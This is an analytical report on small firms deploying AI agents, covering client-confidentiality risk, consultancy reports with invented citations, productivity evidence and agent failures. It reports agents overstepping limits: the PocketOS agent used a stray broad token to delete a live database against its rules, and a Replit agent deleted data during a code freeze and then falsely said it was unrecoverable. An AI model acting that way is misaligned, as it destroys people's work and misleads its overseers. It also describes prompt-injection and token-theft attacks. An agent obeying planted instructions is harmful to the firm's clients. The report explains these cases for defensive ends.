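A consultancy that gives an agent too much access exposes its clients' affairs as well as its own, whereas a joinery business mostly exposes its own. Some of the consultancy's clients also do business with each other.

Suppose that Harbour Café, which owes the joiner £630, is also one of the bookkeeper's clients. Her own agent, working under her login, can read both ledgers. When it drafts a reminder for the joiner, it may see that the café has only £400 in the bank and suggest payment in instalments, which would reveal the café's finances to the joiner. A human bookkeeper can also see both balances, but she knows not to disclose one client's to another.

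KPMG told Lichtenberg that its clients' data would not be used to train Claude and would stay in KPMG's own secure environment. Those promises address the fear that an AI company will learn from the files. They don't help with the café's problem, which arises entirely inside the consultancy, between two files that the agent has permission to read.

The consultancy also has duties to people who never chose the agent. The café hired a bookkeeper and may not know that she uses one. Her clients' 400 or so employees, whose payslips the agent can read, didn't choose the bookkeeper either. None of them can see or change the agent's settings. If the agent sends a payslip to the wrong person, the employee will complain to their employer, who had no say in the settings either, and the employer will turn to the bookkeeper.

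Clients also buy professional work largely on trust. The joiner pays for bookkeeping because he lacks the time or training to do it himself, so he can't easily tell whether it is right. If he learns that an agent has posted nonsense to another client's ledger, he has reason to doubt his own, even if every entry is correct. Professional indemnity insurance may cover the cost of correcting a client's books, but it is unlikely to make up for the loss of clients who leave.

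### Documented failures

The best-known AI failures in consultancy work involved text generators. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report, dated July 2025, cited a made-up court decision and non-existent work by professors at Lund University and the University of Sydney, according to Malay Mail (2025). Deloitte issued a corrected version, said the recommendations had not changed, and sent the department a formal apology dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). It also refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, as CFO Dive reports.

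Unlike the July version, the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a "tool chain" based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund* reports that the department held the licence and that the tools ran on the department's cloud account. A tool chain can involve several steps, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that the AI chose those steps or acted on other software. It produced text, and people at Deloitte put their firm's name to it. A reviewer could have caught the invented references by looking them up. If nobody did so for a A$440,000 report, a busy bookkeeper is unlikely to check every invoice an agent submits for her approval.

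The refund did not end such errors. In 2026, Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. One scenario added costs of A$514 million and A$145 million to get A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Another total was A$311 million too high. The study also contained false references, and one web address had a tag showing it came from ChatGPT, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*.

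Deloitte said it used generative AI to gather research, summarise it and proofread, so this case too involved text generation. It didn't list arithmetic among those uses, so any arithmetic errors may have been human. The state asked for its money back (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). It then suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. For a firm that depends on public contracts, three months without new ones could easily cost more than the fee.

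Two other cases rest on allegations, and the accounts of them do not describe an agent. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that Deloitte's health report for a Canadian province allegedly cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. In New Zealand, the mayor of Wellington claimed that AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, lists double-counted staff and $21.5 million in overstated expenses among the report's errors. Deloitte had not offered a refund.

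Deloitte appears so often partly because governments publish the reports they buy, and academics then read them. Private clients usually don't publish theirs, so outsiders have little chance of finding errors in them, though such errors may be just as common.

Its three main competitors had similar trouble with the free reports they publish to attract clients. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and so has a commercial interest in finding errors, examined several of them. Its findings can be checked against the reports' footnotes, and the Financial Times verified those on PwC. EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes. PwC's Middle East business said it was updating some citations in four reports, one of which was a guide to using agents. PwC had presented a JPMorgan project as a success for agentic AI and cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers as its source,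 according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). The project dated from 2017 or earlier, years before agents of this kind existed.

KPMG's withdrawn report matters most to a firm deciding whether to use agents, because it was about how other organisations use them. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that GPTZero found only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. The report also said that an Emirates chatbot called Sara could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot that can't change bookings.

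## What agents save a small firm

Agents save small firms time, but there is much less evidence that they raise sales or cut the wage bill. In most studies, bookkeepers and programmers get more done with AI, and most owners who use it agree. But many of these studies cover AI that only suggests or drafts. Evidence that letting an agent act brings further benefit comes mainly from programming, where people can usually reverse a bad change.

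### Experiments

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 programmers in all. Access to the AI was assigned at random, so the keenest workers couldn't distort the result by adopting it first. The AI only suggested code as programmers typed, and those with access completed 26% more tasks, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers gained more.

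A small firm can't assume that agents will make its staff more productive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which agentic coding tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes field studies of sales chatbots that talked to customers on their own. On a large retail platform, a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% without worsening returns or ratings. The study compared the chatbot with no service at all, so the result is a fair guide for a shop that leaves messages unanswered overnight, but not for one whose owner replies within minutes. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals, chatbots sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff, but purchases fell by about 80%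 when the chatbot disclosed early on that it was a machine. The drop may be smaller today because customers are more used to chatbots, but a firm that discloses its agent may still not get the full gain.

Who benefits depends on how the AI and the person divide the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. The AI did the repetitive work of finding interested customers, people then tried to persuade them, and the most skilled sellers gained the most. In customer support, where AI suggests ready-made replies, novices tend to gain the most. An owner who is good at selling may therefore benefit from handing over routine calls, while a new employee may benefit more from suggested replies.

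Experiments like these need many workers, so they mostly take place at large companies. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested a reply-suggestion assistant on 5,940 customer service workers, who handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The work at such companies is also more uniform. In the Alibaba trial of agentic AI described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), decision trees already set out the replies and actions for common problems. A bookkeeper with 40 clients has no such decision trees, so an agent that succeeds in a call centre may do less well in her office.

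### Company records

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) is the study closest to the 12-person bookkeeping consultancy. It draws on a survey of 277 accountants and an analysis of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The software in the study classifies transactions, records accruals (amounts earned or owed but not yet paid) and reconciles accounts under an accountant's supervision.

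Among adopters, weekly client support rose by 55%, and about 8.5% of accountants' time moved from routine data entry to more valuable work, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025). CFO Dive reports that firms also closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. In a 40-hour week, the 8.5% shift is 3.4 hours. If all 12 people at the consultancy gained that much, the total would be about 41 hours a week, or one full-time job.

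The 55% may partly reflect which firms adopted the software. Choi and Xie used its gradual rollout to estimate the effects, which is better than comparing users with non-users, but firms with growing client lists may have been the first to want it. The gain also varied with experience. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its answers even when it had flagged them as uncertain, and they gained less.

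The most detailed records come from programming. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. By the end, the average number per programmer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

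AI doesn't account for all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI. After allowing for company-wide changes, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI because it let programmers use as much as they wanted, so a small firm should probably expect smaller gains. It should also expect them to take time, since output rose by only about 12% when a programmer started using AI and took roughly nine months of use to double. In code projects begun before 2022, adopting AI brought a gain of about 12%, which may have been due to chance, compared with 44% in newer projects. A small firm whose records are spread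 across old systems may also gain less.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which only suggests code, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But releases, the versions programmers publish for people to use, rose by only 30%.

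Evidence from small firms' revenue is weaker. *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, from the payroll software company Gusto, found that a ten-percentage-point rise in a workforce's "AI exposure" predicted 2.2% higher monthly revenue six months later. Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring, but growth favors older workers* explains that exposure is a score for how much AI could speed up the tasks in each job. It does not show whether anyone at the firm used AI. Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* found that adopters had about 7% more staff after a year than firms that knew about AI and chose not to use it. That could mean AI helps firms grow, or that growing firms try more new software.

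### What owners report

Owners can tell much more easily whether AI has made a job quicker than whether it has raised sales. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) draws on a survey of a non-random sample of 6,525 American firms with fewer than 500 employees. Among those using AI, 71% said it had increased productivity, 39% said it had improved quality and 31% reported higher sales. Labour costs had not changed at 77% of them. Among the firms whose labour costs had changed, 11% had cut staff because of AI and 10% had added some. Most of these answers describe help with drafting, since 83% of AI users used it for writing or marketing and only 21% for automating processes.

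The British results are similar. Three-quarters of the AI-using firms in DSIT's survey said AI had improved their workforce's productivity, but 77% had seen no change in revenue and only 12% had seen an increase. The productivity figure dropped to 56% when DSIT asked whether employees' overall productivity had increased since the firm adopted AI.

Surveys of more enthusiastic owners give higher figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs business programme. Among those using AI, 93% said it had helped their business, though 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. ColoradoBiz reports that 66% of firms in the survey by the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, an advocacy group, said AI had increased their revenue. The Federal Reserve survey's figure of 31% is less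 than half that and seems more believable. Hale's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* (2026) points to another problem with such answers, since optimists may be quick to credit AI when sales rise.

PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 68% of frequent AI users increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of firms that rarely or never used AI. PYMNTS cautions that this doesn't prove AI caused the growth. Frequent users also estimated that AI saved them outside help worth 16% of revenue, and that they lost 7% because customers used AI instead of hiring them. Both figures are a concern for consultancies, which sell outside help.

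Even a small saving can be worthwhile when the tools are cheap. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of AI users used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). If an owner's time is worth $50 an hour, a $100 subscription pays for itself once it saves two hours a month. However, only 18% of these users had agentic AI, and heavy use of agents can cost far more. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on its main coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per programmer in nine months.

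### Why faster work may not raise output

Saved time reduces the wage bill only if the firm pays for fewer hours. MHL News reports that 59% of workers who use AI at American small businesses put the time it saves into more or better work, while 28% avoid overtime and 23% take breaks or deal with personal matters. Working less overtime is a benefit, but it doesn't save the firm money if the overtime was unpaid.

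Often only a few people in a firm use AI. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that at service firms that had adopted AI, the median share of workers using it was 17%. If each of them got 26% more done, as the programmers with code suggestions did, the firm's output would rise by only about 4%.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

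Checking AI's work can take longer than checking a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In the PYMNTS survey, 14% of small businesses now get paid to fix AI's output.

When one stage speeds up, work piles up at the next. Demirer and colleagues measured how much programmers' output rose at each stage after they adopted all three kinds of coding tool:

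| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

To explain this pattern, they estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. Zero means it can't replace it at all, and their estimate is a low 0.25. As a simplified example, suppose drafts (D) and human checking (H) matter equally to a firm's output (Y). With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

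Y = (½D⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If D and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the drafts without adding any checking raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of drafts would raise it by only 26%, because the amount of checking would then limit output.

Finally, customers have to want the extra output. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen across four large app marketplaces, sharply in two, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Similarly, a bookkeeper with 40 clients who could now handle 50 gains no revenue from the extra capacity until more clients hire her. Demand may catch up in time. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, think the gap between the productivity gains firms perceive and those they can measure probably reflects a delay in revenue.

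### What letting an agent act adds

Few studies separate the gain from drafting with AI from the gain from letting an agent act. The comparison of coding tools by Demirer and colleagues comes closest. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%. Agents added about another 20 percentage points, at most ten of which came from agents that work alone. A person still had to review even those agents' pull requests before the changes joined the main program. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from agents that could change files but couldn't publish the result without a person's review.

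In office work, the time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check compared with doing the job by hand. Suppose an invoice takes the bookkeeper ten minutes by hand. With a chatbot it takes eight, because the chatbot only helps with the wording. If an agent prepares the whole invoice and she spends two minutes checking it, she saves eight minutes. Letting the agent send the invoice unchecked would save her at most two more.

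If someone needs ten seconds to categorise a bank transaction and eight to check the agent's choice, the agent's suggestion saves only two seconds. Letting the agent post the transaction unchecked saves the other eight. Letting an agent act unchecked therefore helps most with large numbers of tiny tasks, and much less with jobs that take a long time to prepare and a moment to check.

Letting an agent act alone also matters when work can't wait for a person. The chatbot on the retail platform raised sales by answering customers who would otherwise have had no reply. If it had only drafted answers for an employee to approve in the morning, many of those customers would probably have bought elsewhere or not at all.

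## How agents cause damage, with and without an attacker

An agent that acts alone saves time, but no one can catch its mistakes before they take effect. In the best-documented accidents, no attacker was involved. An agent ran into a problem during routine work, guessed at a workaround and had enough access to carry it out. Outsiders can misuse the same access, sometimes while the agent is working as its maker intended.

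### The accident chain

A serious accident typically has five links:

1. The agent meets an obstacle, such as a login that doesn't work.
2. It makes a wrong guess about how to get past the obstacle.
3. It has a credential that permits more than the task needs, so the other system accepts the wrong action.
4. The action is irreversible, meaning that the firm can't undo it at acceptable cost.
5. Recovery fails because the backup is missing, out of date or lost along with the original.

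Breaking any one link prevents or reduces the loss. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is posting April's bank transactions to the joiner's ledger, and the ledger rejects them because some are already there. The agent guesses that an earlier import went wrong and deletes every entry for the month to start again, including two days of corrections the bookkeeper had made by hand.

If the agent had asked before deleting the entries, she would have lost nothing. If its login had allowed it to add entries but not delete them, the deletion would have failed. If the ledger had kept deleted entries for a month, she could have restored them in minutes. With a backup from the night before, she would have lost at most a day's work.

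This example uses invented numbers to show how the links combine. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and meets an obstacle in one of every 20, or 500 times. It makes a destructive guess in one of every 100 of those cases, or five times a year. Its credential permits the action in four of the five cases. Half of those actions can't be undone, and the backup fails a quarter of the time, so the firm has one permanent loss every two years on average. If a narrower credential permitted only one destructive action in ten, the firm would average one every 16 years.

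This calculation treats the links as independent, but the weaknesses probably occur together. An owner who connects an agent under her own login is also likely never to have tested a backup. If her credential permits everything and her backups never work, the same figures give five permanent losses every two years.

For many office tasks the chain is shorter, because backups can't undo the action. Nobody can take back an email after a customer has read it, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. The bookkeeper's agent can send invoices and payslips, so a wrong guess could do lasting harm even if she kept perfect backups.

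Obstacles are dangerous because agents often try to get past them instead of stopping. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that models given impossible tasks can adopt unintended strategies. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website during test tasks. Developers train agents largely by rewarding them for finished tasks, which probably makes agents less likely than a careful employee to stop and ask.

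### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, and most of the press coverage relies on that post. It drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

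The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. According to Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting some storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, instead of reporting the problem and waiting.

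Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. The volume (a block of storage) held the live database, but the agent said it hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume.

The agent needed a credential to delete anything at Railway, and it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, according to a trade report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). But the token gave access to everything in the account, including the power to delete the database.

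The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give it commands. Crane said this took nine seconds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the API deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it. A person deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but that safeguard did not cover API requests.

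Recovery seemed to fail too, because the backups had disappeared along with the database. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored its service from that copy and began to rebuild the missing months from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The rental firms had no say in whether PocketOS used an agent, but they lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car.

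Railway supports Crane's account on the central points, even though they reflect badly on its product. Abdelwahab agrees that an agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and that the agent used it to delete a live volume. He also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though Railway may know this only from Crane.

The rest of the story comes from Crane, including the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose, the safety rules he had given the agent and the harm to his customers. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have commented by the time the data came back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

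Crane complained that Railway's tokens carried blanket permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it. But he conceded that the process didn't make this option obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. A small firm that took that route would have been in the same position as PocketOS.

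They also describe the backups differently. Crane understood that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database and that both were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another site.

PocketOS got its data back, most likely all or very nearly all of it within about three days. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked whether anything is missing.

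Many accounts still give a worse outcome because they predate the recovery. The trade report in the AI Incident Database gives the expected rebuilding time as weeks. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery. The 30-hour figure may be a misunderstanding, since Crane was still waiting after about that long to hear whether Railway could recover anything.

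Breaking any one of the five links could have spared PocketOS most of the trouble. If the test version had had the right login details, the agent would have had nothing to fix. The agent could have checked which systems used the volume before deleting it. A token limited to web addresses or to the test version could not have touched the live database, and a backup that Crane controlled himself would have spared him days of uncertainty.

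Railway has since fixed the fourth link by applying the 48-hour delay to API deletions. With that delay in place in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion even if the agent had made the same guess with the same token.

He was also lucky that the offsite copy existed, since he evidently didn't know about it. Railway might not have worked as quickly for a customer whose complaint few people had seen.

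### Three other deletions

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier with Replit's coding agent, which people can use without knowing how to program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent when it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. The agent's explanation, which he published, was that it had "panicked" after getting empty results from the database.

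The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. A more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a separation between test and live databases.

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

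TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel at first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later the same day, TV4 said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

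Press reports differ partly because they drew on different stages of this exchange. According to Digital Trends, Lindqvist did not rule out AI, while Utley (2026), in *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, quotes her as saying it was "not AI". The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and TV4 based its denial on an investigation that outsiders can't examine. The case is too uncertain to count as an accident caused by an agent.

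Nobody disputes that the backup failed, and that failure would have been just as expensive if an employee had caused the loss by pressing the wrong key. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff has to re-edit the season but not refilm it.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of lecture notes from 2023. It had also found one wrong page number, 485 instead of 484, but hadn't corrected it, according to NDTV (2026). Baude restored all the files from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions.

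The reports of Baude's case describe no obstacle, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) treats the deletion as a slip, unlike the deliberate deletion at PocketOS. An agent can therefore do damage without meeting an obstacle, the first link in the chain. The later links still mattered, since the agent only needed to change a few numbers in some documents but was able to delete others.

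| Case | What set it off | What disappeared | What survived | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Login details that didn't match | Live database and, apparently, its backups | Provider's offsite copy | Days of disruption for the firm and its customers |
| Replit | Empty database results, according to the agent | Live database | A version the restore function could reach | Some of the user's time |
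| Swedish season (agent's role disputed) | Unknown | Edited episodes | Raw footage | Several hundred days of work |
| Law professor | No obstacle reported | Syllabus and lecture notes | Earlier versions in Dropbox | Very little |

The size of the loss depended much more on what could be recovered than on how badly the agent had behaved. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file to destroy a company's main asset, but the company apparently recovered everything. In the Swedish case, which may not have involved an agent, far more work was lost because a backup failed.

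Watching an agent is a poor substitute for being able to undo its actions. TechRadar mentions another case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, someone who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost over 4,500 files.

Abdelwahab argues that agents also tend to keep going after they break something, which can make things worse, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. Baude's agent did stop. It listed what it had deleted and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, but he didn't see the message until after lunch.

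### Why a written instruction is no barrier

Crane's and Lemkin's agents each deleted a database despite instructions that prohibited it. According to the trade report in the AI Incident Database, Crane's agent had an explicit rule against running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval. Lemkin had declared a code freeze.

A written rule makes some tool calls less likely, but it can't block any. Railway's server received a valid request with a valid token. It never received Crane's rule, so it couldn't apply it.

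An agent can also break a rule without recognising that it applies. A rule against deleting live data won't stop an agent that believes it is deleting test data, as the PocketOS agent said it had. The owner would need to foresee that particular mistake and write a rule for it, such as "look up every system that uses a volume before deleting it". Few owners of small firms could write such a rule, and fewer would think of it before the mistake happened.

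The rule may also disappear during a long session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the runtime often replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said this had happened to her OpenClaw agent. She had told it to ask before acting, but after the summary left that instruction out, the agent began deleting her email, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

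Written rules are still worth having because they make accidents rarer. But if an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time and the rule matters 1,000 times a year, the chance that the agent breaks it at least once that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent's credential doesn't permit deletion, the chance that it deletes something with that credential is practically zero, however often it tries.

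The agent's apology afterwards is also of little use as evidence. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. But as Live Science points out, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and they may tell users what they want to hear. Crane had just lost his database and was demanding an explanation, so the agent was likely to confess whatever had caused the deletion. A record of the agent's tool calls is better evidence because it shows what the agent looked up and sent, without relying on the agent's description.

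### How outsiders turn an agent against a firm

An attacker who directs an agent can cause damage without the first two steps of an accident, in which the agent meets an obstacle and guesses wrongly. The agent's credential still determines how much harm follows, and the firm may still be unable to undo it.

Prompt injection requires the least access, because the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, without logging in to anything. An attacker could email the bookkeeping consultancy and ask its agent to send out clients' payslips. If the agent complied, the mail service would process the message as ordinary mail from an authorised account.

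Willison, the programmer whose definition of an agent appeared earlier, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. The bookkeeper's agent does all three, which is why she bought it. AI companies train their models to resist planted instructions, and this stops many attempts, but nobody has found a way to make a model reliably tell the firm's instructions from those in a stranger's email.

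Cline, a small software company that makes a coding agent, suffered an attack of this kind in February 2026. The company used an AI system to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit on its public code page. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in a report and use it to obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Shortly after he published his findings, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's program. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, and it installed another agent, OpenClaw, on their computers.

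OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, so the damage was small compared with what the same access could have allowed. Cline had given its sorting system a clerical job, but the system's access let a planted instruction reach the computers of Cline's customers through a series of steps.

A firm that connects an agent to its email or customer records normally signs in once and clicks "allow". The agent's vendor then holds a token that keeps working. An attacker who steals the token can use the same access from anywhere, without having to trick the agent.

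In August 2025, many companies that used Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. Attackers used Drift's access tokens to copy those records over about ten days, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations, including several that sell security products.

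Strong passwords and two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) would not have protected the affected firms, because a token represents a sign-in that has already taken place. The attack also did not require Drift's chat agent to do anything wrong. A consultancy that keeps 25 clients' tokens in one online account, as in the earlier example, creates a similar target on a smaller scale.

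A malicious add-on gets its access from the user, who gives it a credential so that it can work. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on a third-party add-on that let agents send email through Postmark, a service that businesses use for messages such as invoices and password resets. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next one also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

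Testing the add-on before installing it would have revealed nothing, since the early versions were harmless. The agent also behaved correctly throughout, and each customer received the right message. Koi, which sells protection against such threats, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that around 300 organisations were using the add-on, though the second number is a guess. The publisher later removed the add-on from the public library, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

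Backups offer little protection against these attacks. PocketOS could recover its database because someone had another copy. When an attacker copies payslips or customer records, the firm still has its own records but cannot delete the attacker's copy.

### Why small firms are exposed

Small firms tend to have few defences that could stop an accident or an attack. In the OECD survey of firms that use online platforms, Bianchini and colleagues grouped respondents by the number and type of security measures they had in place. 14% had none and 32% had only minimal ones, so 46% had little or no protection. Another 38% had several basic measures, and only 16% went further.

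The most common measures were secure passwords (60% of firms) and two-factor authentication (57%). About half regularly updated their antivirus software and operating systems, and 34% reported having a firewall or a virtual private network, which encrypts a connection. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have had a firewall without knowing it. Only 12% gave staff formal security training.

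In the same survey, 22% of firms said they had been hacked at some point, including by ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access) and attacks that overload a website. The 22% is not an annual rate, and it doesn't show how many breaches were serious or whether any involved an agent. It leaves out respondents who answered "I don't know", and some firms that answered no may have had a breach without noticing.

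These percentages are also rough because Bianchini and colleagues gave every country equal weight when averaging the results, although the sample included 1,376 firms from Japan and only 23 each from Finland and the United States. One American firm therefore counted for about as much as 60 Japanese ones. Security at a typical small firm may well be worse than in the sample, because of how the survey recruited firms.

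The survey also understates the problem for firms with agents, because the most common measures are meant to keep out people without a valid login, and an agent has one. A strong password wouldn't have protected PocketOS's database or Baude's lecture notes, and antivirus software isn't designed to stop an authorised program from deleting a file. Even a firm in the survey's best-protected group could give an agent the owner's login and have no way to undo what it does.

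PocketOS was better placed than most small firms because its founder ran a software company, knew what a staging environment was, had written safety rules for his agent and could explain the failure to Railway's chief executive in technical detail. He still didn't know what the token could do or where his backups were. The 12-person bookkeeping consultancy has connected 40 clients' ledgers to its agent, and nobody there would know to ask about either.

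## How likely a high-profile incident is

A high-profile incident is a harmful event caused by an agent and reported by national or international news media. How often these incidents happen depends heavily on how many agents are in use. The bookkeeper's agent will probably never cause a loss that makes the national news, even though nobody at her firm knows exactly what it can access. Across all small firms, however, at least one such loss a year is very likely, and PocketOS has already had one.

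### One firm's risk and everyone's

The expected number of serious incidents in a year (λ) is the number of firms (N), times the number of actions each firm's agents take (a), times the chance that a single action causes a serious loss (p):

λ = N × a × p

The chance of at least one incident is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

Here e is a constant of about 2.718, and e^(−λ) is the chance that the whole year passes without a serious loss.

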